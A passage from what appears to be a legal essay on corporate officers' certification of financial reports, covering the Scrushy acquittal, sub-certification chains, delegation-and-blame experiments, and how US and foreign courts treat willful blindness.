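Luck also played a part, because the trial might have ended in a hung jury if Bowdre had not replaced Willis Vest, a juror who fell ill. Vest told *The New York Times* that he had been one of two jurors holding out for conviction, and that Murphy's testimony had impressed him most. Doubts about the witnesses seem to best explain the acquittal, and Scrushy's local campaign may have made jurors more likely to doubt them.

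### What a civil judge found

In April 2007 Scrushy settled the SEC's lawsuit for $81 million. The settlement permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company, according to the SEC.

Shareholders also sued Scrushy on HealthSouth's behalf in an Alabama state court. They had to show only that their claims were more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors had needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In June 2009 Judge Allwin Horn, sitting without a jury, ordered Scrushy to pay $2.876 billion. Horn reached the "firm and confident conclusion" that Scrushy had known of the fraud and taken part in it since the summer of 1996, as Legal Newsline reported in *HealthSouth founder loses $2.9B appeal*.

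Horn heard from five former finance officers but had his own doubts about the witnesses. He referred to "six testifying felons", according to The D&O Diary's *The 3 Billion Man and Other Web Notes* (2009). But he could also rely on Scrushy's testimony in an earlier case about the financial information that a chief executive must receive. Horn called this testimony an "unwitting confession", because it showed that a fraud of even a billion dollars could not go on for years without the chief executive's knowledge. Appeals courts have refused to draw a similar inference from a Section 302 certification alone. Horn's inference was stronger because it rested on Scrushy's own account of the job and on the fraud's enormous size.

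The lower standard of proof explains only part of the difference between the two outcomes. Scrushy did not testify at his criminal trial, but in the civil case he testified and denied wrongdoing, so Horn could judge his credibility directly.

Horn also found that, in any event, Scrushy had breached his duty of loyalty by "consciously disregarding his responsibilities to HealthSouth", a ground that was not available to the jury under Section 906. A finding like this could cover B or C, since it doesn't require proof that the officer knew of the fraud. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the judgment, but Scrushy's appeal was about jurisdiction and two of HealthSouth's business projects, so the court did not review Horn's findings about Scrushy's knowledge.

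### Why prosecutors usually charge fraud

A certification charge rarely makes conviction easier. The defence lawyer Timothy Hoeffner called it "just another variation on the basic charge" in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Jurors who think that a chief executive knew about a fraud will probably convict on the fraud counts anyway, and the certification count fails unless they think so. The signature shows who vouched for the figures and when, but the dispute at HealthSouth was over what Scrushy knew.

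An extra count can also make a trial harder to follow. Steven Smith, another litigator, told The New York Sun that jurors would have struggled to focus on the certification question within a 37-page verdict form. He thought prosecutors should bring fewer charges, but would have dropped side counts such as money laundering first. A certification charge would probably be most useful against an officer who had no part in a fraud, learned of it just before the filing deadline, and signed anyway. Prosecutors could then focus on the signing without having to prove that the officer joined a scheme.

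Scrushy's acquittal is therefore weak evidence about Section 906. Three months earlier, a New York jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, who also said he hadn't known about his subordinates' fraud. Jacob Frenkel, a former federal prosecutor, cited "different jury, different city, different facts" when he warned CNN/Money against comparing such trials.

Donald Watkins, one of Scrushy's lawyers, claimed in 2007 that 83 chief executives had faced securities fraud charges since 2002 and that all except Scrushy had been convicted. Watkins was boasting about his own client, and his figures don't separate out certification charges. To judge Section 906 fairly, we would need the number of charges, guilty pleas and convictions under it, which the lawyers who commented on the verdict did not supply.

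The threat of punishment may have had more effect at HealthSouth than the charges did. CBS News reported that in mid-2002, as Congress was introducing the new penalties, lower-level employees balked at continuing the fraud and the scheme began to unravel.

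## Sub-certifications: how signatures pass down a company

The HealthSouth employees who balked in 2002 had seen the false entries themselves, but most chief executives have to rely on what people further down tell them. Many American companies now have subordinates sign statements, called sub-certifications, about the parts of the business they run. The chief executive and chief financial officer then sign their Section 302 and Section 906 certifications.

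Neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications. Dave Lynn writes in *One More Anniversary* (2022) that the SEC has given no substantive guidance on how to use them. Companies have therefore designed their own processes, which vary a lot.

### How the process works

A company first has to choose who signs. Donald Meiers, a lawyer who spoke to Compliance Week, generally starts below the top two officers, with the five or six people who matter most to the filing. Large companies may go further down and collect forms from the heads of regions, product lines and departments such as tax. Suppliers can sign too, as they did for TSB Bank. Meiers complained that companies too often ask for signatures from people who lack the responsibility or expertise to make the statement.

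Chris Hall, another lawyer, told Compliance Week that companies commonly copy the Section 302 wording into the forms they send down the chain. A regional manager who signs such a form vouches for the whole company's accounts without being able to judge them. FindLaw recommends fitting the form to what each signer knows, and in some cases asking for specific facts instead of general conclusions. "My region has made no side agreements with customers" is more useful than "my region's accounts are fair", because the signer can check it and an investigator can later show if it was false.

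The forms usually go out around the end of the quarter, and signers list anything they can't confirm as an exception. Typically the controller (the company's chief accountant) or the legal department collects the forms, chases missing ones and follows up on the exceptions. Serious exceptions go to a disclosure committee, a group of managers who decide what the report must include. The chief executive and finance chief often get only a summary, so the person who writes it strongly influences what they know when they sign.

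Practitioners agree that the forms don't replace the officers' own work. Stephen Poss, a lawyer, told Compliance Week that some chief executives think sub-certifications are all they need before signing, and he advised against relying on them alone. Lynn suggests asking whether subordinates take real steps before they sign or treat the form as a formality, and whether the company has a plan for someone who refuses to sign. Jim DeLoach, a risk consultant, thought most companies were doing sub-certification badly. He wanted the people who run each process to assess whether its controls work, which takes much more effort than signing a form.

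### How true statements add up to a false one

Suppose a company sells kitchen equipment through distributors in six regions. In the last week of the quarter, the sales manager in each region persuades distributors to take extra machines by promising that they can return whatever they don't sell. Most of the machines will come back, so the company should not count them as sales, but it does, which adds $900,000 to each region's profit. Head office has told the regions to report only accounting exceptions above $1 million.

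| Signer | What the signer declares | What gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regional sales manager | "Every sale recorded in my region has a signed order." A note adds, "Some distributors may return unsold machines." | The amount, because the form has no space for it |
| Regional accountant | "To the best of my knowledge, my region has no exception above $1 million." | The $900,000, because it is under the limit |
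| Divisional finance head | "All six regions have returned their forms, and none reported an exception above $1 million." | The sales managers' notes |
| Group controller | "Every division has sent me a clean form, and I know of no significant problem." | Any sign that six regions did the same thing |

The company reports a quarterly profit of $50 million, which is $5.4 million too high. Every statement in the table is true. The chief executive and finance chief then certify under Section 906 that the report fairly presents the company's results. Their certification is false, but neither has committed a crime because neither knew it was false.

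The regional accountant's knowledge qualifier did little harm here, since the statement would have been true without it. The limit did more harm, because each region stayed below it and nobody had the job of adding the regions together. Lowering the limit to $500,000 would have caught this problem, but it would also have produced many more exceptions for someone to summarise. It would be better to make one person responsible for the total. The group controller could ask every region for the value of all machines shipped with a right of return, however small, and sign a statement about the sum.

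The finance chief does not clearly match any one of the five signers. Collecting a stack of clean forms is a weaker inquiry than E's, because E questioned people and asked for the underlying records. If shipments jumped in the last week of the quarter and any competent finance chief would have asked why, this one is D. A finance chief who set the $1 million limit to hear less would be closer to B, but that motive would be very hard to prove because companies have good reasons to set limits.

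### How much bad news gets through

The example has four layers below the two top officers. Suppose each layer independently passes on a piece of bad news with probability 0.8. The news then reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For a 90% chance, each layer would have to pass on more than 97% of the bad news it receives.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the independence assumption is probably wrong. Managers in one company share bonuses and a culture, so they may tend to speak up or keep quiet together. If all four layers always acted alike, the news would get through 80% of the time. The chance could also be lower than independence implies, because once one layer has softened a warning, the next may find it easier to drop. If the four layers passed the news on with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, it would reach the top only about 17% of the time.

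The probabilities will also depend on how serious the problem is. A manager has much more reason to hide a fraud than a late invoice, so a company that tests its process on routine exceptions could easily overestimate how well it handles serious ones.

### Whether witnesses still speak up

Sub-certification could make employees less likely to report fraud. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, tested this in an experiment on subordinates who know a superior has committed fraud. They varied whether the superior had signed a sub-certification and whether the subordinate discovered the fraud before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC.

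When the superior had signed, participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud and were less willing to report it, partly because they felt less responsible. This is a little surprising, because a false signature makes the superior's conduct worse. Participants may have felt that the signature made the matter the superior's responsibility. The researchers had also expected people to report less after the filing, because management would seem less willing to investigate by then, but timing made no difference.

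The experiment measured intentions, and people who face a real boss may behave differently. It also tested the effect of the superior's signature, not what happens when the witness also signs. A witness who must declare "I know of no fraud in my department" might feel more responsible. If so, the danger is greatest where a company collects signatures from managers but not from the accountants and clerks who work for them.

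### Who gets the blame

Executives may also like sub-certification because it shifts blame. Economists have studied something similar with the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which players either divided the money themselves or hired agents to do it, over several rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

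*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured the blame directly. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to share. A dictator could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player, the delegate, and 1 point each to two recipients. The dictator could also let the delegate choose. Afterwards, one recipient could give up a point to deduct up to seven from the other players.

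Recipients took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves. When the dictator delegated and the delegate chose the same split, recipients took only 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating was also the most profitable choice for dictators, with an expected 5.93 points compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly. Dictators seem to have understood this, since only 17% delegated when recipients couldn't punish anyone, but 56% did when they could. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and recipients never learned to punish delegating dictators more.

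Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that blame depends on how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. The chance of the unfair split was about 39% before anyone moved and 40% once a dictator delegated, so by this measure a dictator who delegated bears about 2% of the responsibility. Recipients gave such dictators about a quarter of the punishment. They punished dictators more when a die chose the unfair split, deducting 2.98 points. Delegating to a person shifts more blame than leaving the choice to a random device, so a subordinate's signature may protect an executive from blame better than bad luck does.

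Delegation may shift blame even when the delegate has no power. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports an experiment in which people escaped blame by delegating to intermediaries who had no control over the outcome. A junior manager who receives a form with instructions to sign and return it is in a similar position to those intermediaries.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, repeated the Zurich punishment experiment online with American students and found the same pattern of blame, though weaker. Dictators lost 1.96 points when they chose the unfair split themselves and 1.00 when a delegate chose it. But only 12% of dictators delegated, so the finding that delegation reduces punishment looks more secure than the finding that people delegate to avoid it.

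Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Why the boss always gets the blame* describes an experiment in which people blamed a boss more than an employee, whether or not the boss had made the poor decision. This is roughly the opposite of the Zurich result, perhaps because the Zurich players were strangers with randomly assigned roles, and none was another player's boss.

Several people sign in a chain, so it also matters whether observers blame the person who starts a problem or the person whose action makes it final. An earlier experiment on groups that decide in sequence found that recipients punished the decisive player most. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, added default options and sometimes assigned roles by school grades. Among her 270 participants, being the first to choose the unequal split drew more punishment than being decisive. *Who Is to Blame When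 Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* likewise reports four experiments in which a total of 1,777 participants traced harm back to whoever began the chain. In the kitchen-equipment company, that would be the sales managers, even though nothing false reaches investors until the two top officers sign.

None of these experiments tested sub-certification. A dictator who delegates gives up the decision, while a chief executive who collects forms still signs the final certification, so blame probably shifts less. Collecting forms may also leave the chief executive knowing less, which the delegation experiments left out. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replicated an older finding that people act more selfishly when they can avoid learning how their choices affect others.

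Lynn explains that forms in which subordinates state that the report complied make it harder for prosecutors in a Section 906 case to prove the officer knew otherwise. More specific statements make a stronger defence. At HealthSouth, for example, forms from the finance chiefs reporting no problems would have supported Scrushy's claim that "the family" deceived him.

### When sub-certification helps

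Even so, a company with no sub-certifications may be worse off. The people who know about a problem are often several levels below the top, and a company that uses the form at least questions them and keeps a dated record of their answers. At the kitchen-equipment company, an investigator who found the sales managers' six notes could quickly work out what had happened and where the warning stopped.

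The record also makes it easier to hold subordinates responsible when they lie. John Carney, a former head of securities fraud prosecution at the Justice Department, told Compliance Week that lower-level employees had always been able to argue that they were only following orders. He thought the authorities were more likely to pursue someone who had signed a false certification that others relied on. According to Poss, the charge could be aiding and abetting a securities violation, or causing a company to keep false books. An honest subordinate can cite this risk when refusing a superior's request for a false entry.

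Signing may also make some people behave better, but the evidence is limited. CPA Practice Advisor (2016) described an experiment in which participants played managers who had to decide whether to continue failing projects they had promoted. About half initialled a short form accepting responsibility for the decision. It reported that signing had a good effect in the main sample of 103 people, who had been promised that their decisions would stay confidential. The effect disappeared when participants learned of a 5% chance that internal auditors would review their decisions and report to their superior. Real sub-certifications go to superiors and may well face an audit, so companies probably can't count on the signature alone to improve conduct.

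For sub-certification to work, signers need questions they can answer from their own records, and enough time to check them. Someone has to be responsible for totals that cross departments. The top officers should also see at least some of the exceptions in the signers' own words, particularly when several people have written similar notes. This would have helped at the kitchen-equipment company, where the six notes were alarming only when read together.

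Companies also need a second route for bad news to reach the top. Suppose signers could also report exceptions directly to the audit committee, and this route worked with probability 0.8, independently of the four-layer chain. The chance that a warning reached either the officers or the committee would rise from 41% to about 88%. The improvement would be smaller if the managers who block the first route could also discourage people from using the second.

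A direct route matters most when the top officers are part of the fraud, as HealthSouth's finance chiefs were. Even if every form had been honest, the forms would have gone up to people who already knew about the fraud. Sub-certifications can expose such a fraud only if someone outside management reads them.

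## Willful blindness: the legal test and its limits

A law like Section 906 covers B, who told the laboratory to hold back its results, only if courts count willful blindness as knowledge. US courts do, but they disagree about whether the doctrine also covers someone like C, who had the same warning and didn't call the laboratory.

### From marked copper to a deep fryer

English judges developed the idea of willful blindness in the nineteenth century. In *Regina v. Sleep* (1861), an ironmonger shipped a cask of copper, some of which bore the mark of government stores. Possessing marked stores was a crime, but the jury did not find that he knew about the mark, so the judges quashed his conviction. Justice Willes observed that the jury also had not found that the ironmonger "wilfully shut his eyes to the fact", which left open the possibility of convicting someone who had.

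The US Supreme Court endorsed a similar idea in 1899, in the case of Spurr, a bank officer who had certified a cheque that the customer's account could not cover. The Court said that an officer broke the law willfully if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the money was there.

*Patently Unusual* (O'Toole, 2011), a defence lawyer's commentary, traces the modern doctrine to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A man in a Mexican bar offered Charles Jewell marijuana. Jewell refused it but accepted $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car contained 100 pounds of marijuana, which Jewell said he hadn't known about. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction, relying on the *Model Penal Code*'s clause that treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented, partly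 because the jury instructions omitted the Code's exception for a person who actually believes the fact does not exist.

Prosecutors soon used the doctrine against executives as well as drug couriers. O'Toole was uneasy about this. Drug couriers have an obvious reason to stay ignorant, whereas managers may be ignorant because of ordinary bad management.

The Supreme Court first defined willful blindness in 2011, in a patent dispute over a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The SEB fryer had no US patent markings because it was made for sale abroad. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's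 design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. The letter was much like a clean sub-certification in that it was accurate but offered almost no assurance, because the lawyer who wrote it didn't know about the copying.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. Pentalpha replied that it had not known about the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011) that liability required knowledge, but that willful blindness was enough to prove it. To be willfully blind, a defendant must personally think it very likely that a fact is true and must also "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

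The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court thought this test too weak, because a risk can fall well short of a high probability and disregarding it requires no active effort. The Court placed willful blindness above recklessness and negligence, and defined those two terms much as the *Model Penal Code* does.

Pentalpha lost anyway. Its president, John Sham, held US patents and knew that goods made for other markets usually lacked US patent markings. The justices could not "fathom" why he had withheld information from the lawyer, except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham said only that patent searches are not easy and that he hired lawyers for that reason.

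Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a law by analogy, even if both states of mind deserve equal blame, which he doubted. Someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because jurors can infer knowledge from a person's efforts to avoid proof, and a belief doesn't always have to be certain to count as knowledge in law. This is a reasonable way to think about B, because an officer who tells a laboratory to hold back a result probably has a good idea of what it will show.

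Kennedy also objected that the Court appeared to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge, even though this was a civil case in which no criminal defence lawyers had argued. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) agreed that the decision might reach that far, and noted that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge.

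The majority believed it was only restating what the appeals courts already agreed on. O'Toole disputed this because few if any of those courts had required separate proof of deliberate actions. The Court's own footnote supports him. It cites an Eighth Circuit case in which ignorance was deliberate if a person with clear warning signs "intentionally failed to investigate", and a Seventh Circuit case that used the phrase "active indifference to the truth". Both phrases describe C quite well, so the Court adopted a test that seems to let C go while citing cases under which C would be convicted. Lower courts have disagreed about people like C ever since.

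### What judges tell juries

In a criminal trial, willful blindness usually appears as a paragraph in the judge's instructions to the jury. Lawyers call it the ostrich, conscious avoidance or deliberate ignorance instruction. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, jurors may find that a defendant acted knowingly if the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and "deliberately avoided learning the truth". They may not find knowledge on this basis if the defendant actually believed the opposite, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

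The model jury instruction's phrase "deliberately avoided" is looser than the fryer case's "deliberate actions". Arturo Cardoza, convicted by a jury of importing fentanyl, argued that the instruction misstates the law, but the Ninth Circuit affirmed his conviction in *United States v. Cardoza* (2024). The Supreme Court has had at least one chance to settle how judges should instruct juries after the fryer case, but it declined to hear Wesley Walton's petition in January 2013, according to the defence lawyers' association NACDL.

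A judge may give a willful blindness instruction if the defendant denies knowledge and the evidence would let jurors find deliberate avoidance. The instruction is improper if the evidence supports only actual knowledge or complete innocence. Scrushy's trial came close to this because the finance chiefs described direct conversations with him about the fraud.

Prosecutors can argue both actual knowledge and willful blindness in the same case. In *United States v. Ramos-Atondo* (2013), as summarised by Willamette Law Online, the defendants said they hadn't known that a smuggling boat carried drugs. The Ninth Circuit allowed a willful blindness instruction even though the government also had evidence that they did know.

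Prosecutors used both actual knowledge and willful blindness against the heads of WorldCom and Enron. At Bernard Ebbers's trial in 2005, WorldCom's finance chief testified that he had told Ebbers about the false accounts. The judge also let the jury convict if Ebbers had consciously avoided learning about them, and the Second Circuit approved that instruction in 2006. The judge at the 2006 trial of Enron's Jeffrey Skilling and Kenneth Lay gave a similar instruction over the defence's objections, and Skilling challenged it unsuccessfully on appeal. Jurors who distrusted the cooperating witnesses could have convicted on the basis of willful blindness instead, but the verdicts don't show whether any did.

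Critics worry that jurors will use willful blindness to punish bad management. After the Enron verdict, one juror, an elementary school principal, told reporters that he couldn't claim not to know what his teachers were doing, and that he would be responsible if a child got lost. Taken literally, that standard is closer to negligence than to willful blindness. The Heritage Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Willful Blindness Doctrine* argues that courts have also stretched the doctrine to cover recklessness.

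An appeal may not correct an unjustified willful blindness instruction. O'Toole notes that some appeals courts treat the error as harmless whenever there was evidence of actual knowledge, because they assume the jury relied on that evidence instead. Prosecutors in those courts therefore have little reason not to ask for the instruction.

According to a commentary on Casemine, the Sixth Circuit accepted in 2025 that deliberate ignorance can show that a person knew a conspiracy's unlawful purpose, but cannot show that the person agreed to join it.

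### Is failing to ask a deliberate action?

In *United States v. Macias* (7th Cir. 2015), Judge Richard Posner gave the clearest argument that it isn't. Macias had moved money from the United States to Mexico for a drug cartel. He had once smuggled migrants, and he testified that he assumed the money came from migrant smuggling and never asked. A federal agent testified that the sums were far too large for that. The jury convicted Macias of drug conspiracy, and he received 25 years.

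Posner reversed the conviction because the trial judge should not have given the ostrich instruction. Macias would have been an ostrich if a cartel member had offered to explain what they smuggled and he had replied "I don't want to know". But he did nothing to stop the truth from reaching him, and his job of moving money gave him no "need or duty to know" where it came from. Posner borrowed a comparison from an earlier case about a landlord whose tenants were running an illegal betting operation. The landlord would be avoiding the truth if he changed his route to work so as not to see the house, but merely incurious if he never bothered to drive past it.

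The same court reached the opposite result in August 2026 for someone who did have a duty to know. Carrie Musselman, an Illinois chiropractor, owned a clinic that stuck small pain-relief devices on patients' ears. The devices fell off after about a week. The clinic billed Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, under a code for surgically implanted devices. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the clinic $500 or less and took five to ten minutes to fit.

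Six employees questioned the code. Musselman told one to "stay in [his] lane" and threw away research that another gave her. The jury convicted her of healthcare fraud and five counts of wire fraud, and she received 20 months in prison. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), the court accepted that there was little evidence of physical steps to avoid the truth. But Musselman owned the business and oversaw its billing, which gave her a "heightened obligation" to investigate, so failing to ask natural and obvious questions could itself be evidence of deliberate avoidance.

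Musselman did write to the device's manufacturer that she was worried about committing fraud, and it referred her to one of its own consultants, who approved the code. The court gave her little credit for asking, because both an adviser and an article had warned her not to trust vendors on billing. She could have asked Medicare or an independent billing expert. An officer who relies on sub-certifications could make the same mistake by taking every awkward question to the one deputy who always says that things are fine.

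The trial judge had understandably called the decision to give the instruction "a close call". The instruction told jurors not to convict Musselman merely because she "failed to make an effort to discover the truth", yet her failure to ask the right people was much of the case against her. Jurors can follow the instruction and still consider that failure if they treat it as evidence that she decided to stay ignorant and not as the offence itself, but that is a subtle distinction to explain to a jury.

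Other recent decisions also gave weight to a failure to ask. David Katz was the manager and compliance officer of a cheque-cashing firm in Oregon that filed hundreds of reports to the government containing a customer's fake name and fake Social Security numbers. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a deliberate ignorance instruction in *United States v. Katz* (2026), partly because Katz asked no questions when the customer gave a different Social Security number from the one he had used for eight years. But Katz was much more active than C. He had told the customer to take cheques above $5,000 to another branch and warned him that the tax authorities were investigating. Kim (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Backs $58M IcomTech Ponzi Convictions, Sentences* that in April 2026 the Second Circuit upheld convictions over a $58 million cryptocurrency fraud because "sufficient red flags existed" to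 justify the instruction.

The remaining case, *United States v. Alli*, is about a man who signed documents without reading them. Alexander Alli's company obtained an $80,500 pandemic loan with an application that claimed $250,000 in revenue, though he put the real figure at about $70,000. He said that his girlfriend, also his accountant, had filled in the application and that he "just signed" the loan papers. Chief Judge Pryor (2026) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that jurors could infer that Alli knew what he had signed or had deliberately avoided knowing. Because Alli had described himself as cautious about debt, they could conclude that he would normally have read the terms of such a large loan. This inference is rather generous, since many people sign long documents unread because reading them is dull. A concurring judge, Gerald Tjoflat, also pointed out that on Alli's account nothing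 his girlfriend said had given him reason to suspect a crime.

B meets the test under all of these decisions if B believed the foreman. Telling the laboratory to wait until the filing date is a deliberate action, and the choice of date makes the purpose plain. Willful blindness requires a belief that a leak was highly probable, so B's best defence would be that the foreman often raised false alarms and that B thought this was another one.

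C's position depends on the court. Read literally, the Supreme Court's test does not cover someone who merely fails to make a telephone call. But C had to sign a statement about the plant's releases and so had a duty to know, which Macias did not, and the Seventh Circuit might now let a jury decide. The case against C would still be weaker than the one against Musselman, because C ignored one warning from one foreman. C also can't argue that checking was too dangerous, since C only had to call the laboratory. A driver called Heredia gave that excuse in a 2007 case. According to Justia, she said that she became suspicious only after the last motorway exit before a checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over and look.

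C's reason for not calling could matter too. O'Toole lists appeals courts that have required proof that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to escape prosecution, while others have rejected that requirement. An officer who meant to call and forgot would be safe under either view, since forgetting isn't deliberate.

### Ignorance arranged early, or by other people

Suppose the plant officer arranged in 2020 for all laboratory results to stop at a deputy's desk, and the valve leaks in 2026. The officer acted deliberately in 2020 but had no reason then to believe that this particular leak was probable. Because of the arrangement, the officer suspects nothing in 2026. The Supreme Court's test requires a belief about a fact and an action to avoid learning that same fact, and this officer never has both.

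Pentalpha also took its steps early, but it already believed that SEB's fryer was probably patented when it hired the uninformed lawyer. To convict the plant officer, a prosecutor would need similar evidence, such as proof that the officer kept the arrangement in place after a later warning about leaking valves. Even then, the defence would argue that leaving an old system alone is not an action. The cases offer little guidance because they tend to involve drug couriers, who rarely design reporting systems. If the law requires a statement about the system itself, as Section 302 does, it may be easier to punish the officer for making a false one.

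If deputies keep the results from the officer on their own initiative, so that the officer can sign with a clear conscience, the officer is D or E, depending on whether a competent officer would have noticed. Posner thought the cartel had probably kept information from Macias in a similar way, because a sensible cartel tells its helpers only what they need to know. "A total dupe is not a conspirator", he wrote. A deputy who knows about the leak may still be liable, because US law can punish a person who deliberately causes someone else to commit the prohibited act, even if the other person is innocent.

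The difficult case is an officer who half knows about the shielding. If a deputy says "You're better off not seeing this" and the officer answers "Thank you", that is very close to Posner's example of ostrich behaviour. If the officer only nods, a jury could still find agreement. But if everyone in the company understands that the officer dislikes bad news, the shielding may happen without any such conversation.

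### How other legal systems treat B and C

National courts would probably apply the penalties in an international agreement, and they define knowledge differently. The table shows roughly which signers each test covers. It omits A, who knows, and E, who inquired properly and isn't meant to be caught by any of these tests.

| Law | Test | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal courts | Belief in a high probability, and deliberate actions to avoid learning the truth | Yes | Disputed | No |
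| England | A well-grounded suspicion of specific facts, and a decision not to confirm them | Yes | If C chose not to ask | No |
| Canada | Awareness of the need to inquire, and a choice not to, so as to stay ignorant | Yes | If C wanted to stay ignorant | No |
| Germany, conditional intent | Seeing that the fact is possible and accepting it | Yes | Probably | No |
| China, "knowingly" | Actual knowledge, or for some offences "should have known" | Probably | Probably | Disputed |
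| Rome Statute, Article 30 | Awareness that the fact exists | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, civilian superiors | Knowledge, or conscious disregard of information that clearly indicates crimes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, military commanders | Knew or should have known | Yes | Yes | Yes |

English courts do not require an outward act. In *Roper v Taylor's Central Garages* (1951), Justice Devlin treated a person as knowing a fact if the person deliberately avoided inquiries "the results of which he might not care to have", but not if the person merely neglected to inquire.

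The leading civil case on what English lawyers call "blind-eye" knowledge concerns the *Star Sea*, a ship badly damaged by fire in 1990. The master did not know how to use the fire-extinguishing system properly. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to his incompetence after earlier fires on related ships. The House of Lords ruled for the owners in 2001. The owners' management had been poor, but blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts" and a deliberate decision not to confirm it. C, who had a warning about a specific valve, could easily meet this test, but the officer who set up a reporting structure in 2020 could not, having never suspected any specific leak.

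Canada's Supreme Court takes a similar view. In *Sansregret v The Queen* (1985), it defined a willfully blind person as someone who becomes aware of the need for an inquiry but declines to make it "because he does not wish to know the truth". In *R v Briscoe* (2010), it upheld the Alberta Court of Appeal's order for a new trial of a man who had driven a group to the place where some of them murdered a girl. He told police he had said to the others, "Don't do it around me." The court thought "deliberate ignorance" was a better name for the doctrine because the person actively suppresses a suspicion. The suppression can be entirely mental, so C's silence is no defence if C kept quiet to avoid the answer.

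German law largely avoids the question of what counts as an action, because conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) is enough for most intentional crimes. A person has conditional intent if they saw that something was possible and accepted it, even without wanting it. In a well-known case from 1955, two robbers feared that strangling their victim with a leather belt might kill him, so they used a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the belt, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found conditional intent to kill, although the robbers would have preferred him to live. On this approach, B and C are in much the same position, because both thought the leak likely and signed anyway. C would lack conditional intent only if C had seriously trusted, and not just vaguely hoped, that the valve had held.

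Translation could undo this, because some German offences require certain knowledge, and conditional intent does not satisfy them. If Germany translated a treaty's "knowingly" using the wording of one of those offences, B and C might both escape liability. But Germany already punishes some careless false statements. A false declaration in lieu of an oath, made to a competent authority, carries up to three years in prison if intentional and up to one year if negligent. If a verifier's attestation took that form, even D could be guilty.

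In Chinese criminal law, the term usually translated as "knowingly" is *mingzhi*. The general definition of intent covers people who know that their act will cause harm and either want the harm or let it happen, which resembles conditional intent. For particular offences, official interpretations have extended *mingzhi* to people who "should have known". In 2007, China's highest court, chief prosecution office and police ministry did this for drug crimes by listing suspicious circumstances, such as accepting unusually high pay to carry a package. A defendant who cannot reasonably explain such a circumstance may count as someone who should have known, unless there is evidence that others deceived the defendant.

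"Should have known" sounds like a negligence standard, which would cover D. Many Chinese scholars read it more narrowly, to mean knowledge that a court infers from the circumstances, because the offences are intentional. The exception for people who were deceived fits that reading and would protect E. In practice, the difference from US law may be that C would have to explain why a warning that the valve had almost certainly leaked led to no inquiry.

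The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court shows what wording many states have accepted, although it covers crimes such as genocide and war crimes and would not apply to a false attestation. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as "awareness that a circumstance exists". It doesn't mention willful blindness, and the court's judges have rejected conditional intent as a general substitute.

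Article 28 is broader because it deals with people in charge of others. A superior with effective control over subordinates can be responsible for their crimes after failing to take reasonable measures against those crimes. Civilian superiors must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, so B and C would both meet that standard. D probably would not, because D never consciously disregarded anything. For military commanders, it is enough that they "should have known". In 2009, the court's pre-trial judges in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, read those words as imposing an active duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing. A commander who had arranged years earlier to hear no bad news would already be breaching that duty, whatever the commander suspected when the crimes took place.

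## Whether deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge

When courts punish B, who told the laboratory to hold back its results, under the same law as A, who read them, they usually say that the two are equally to blame. If they aren't, the punishment is unfair to B, even if it is useful to prosecutors. Most of the literature is about drug couriers, but *Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) starts with the chief executive of a car company, who correctly suspects that middle managers are doctoring its emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter to him again, and not to discuss it with any engineers who might know.

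### The argument for equal punishment

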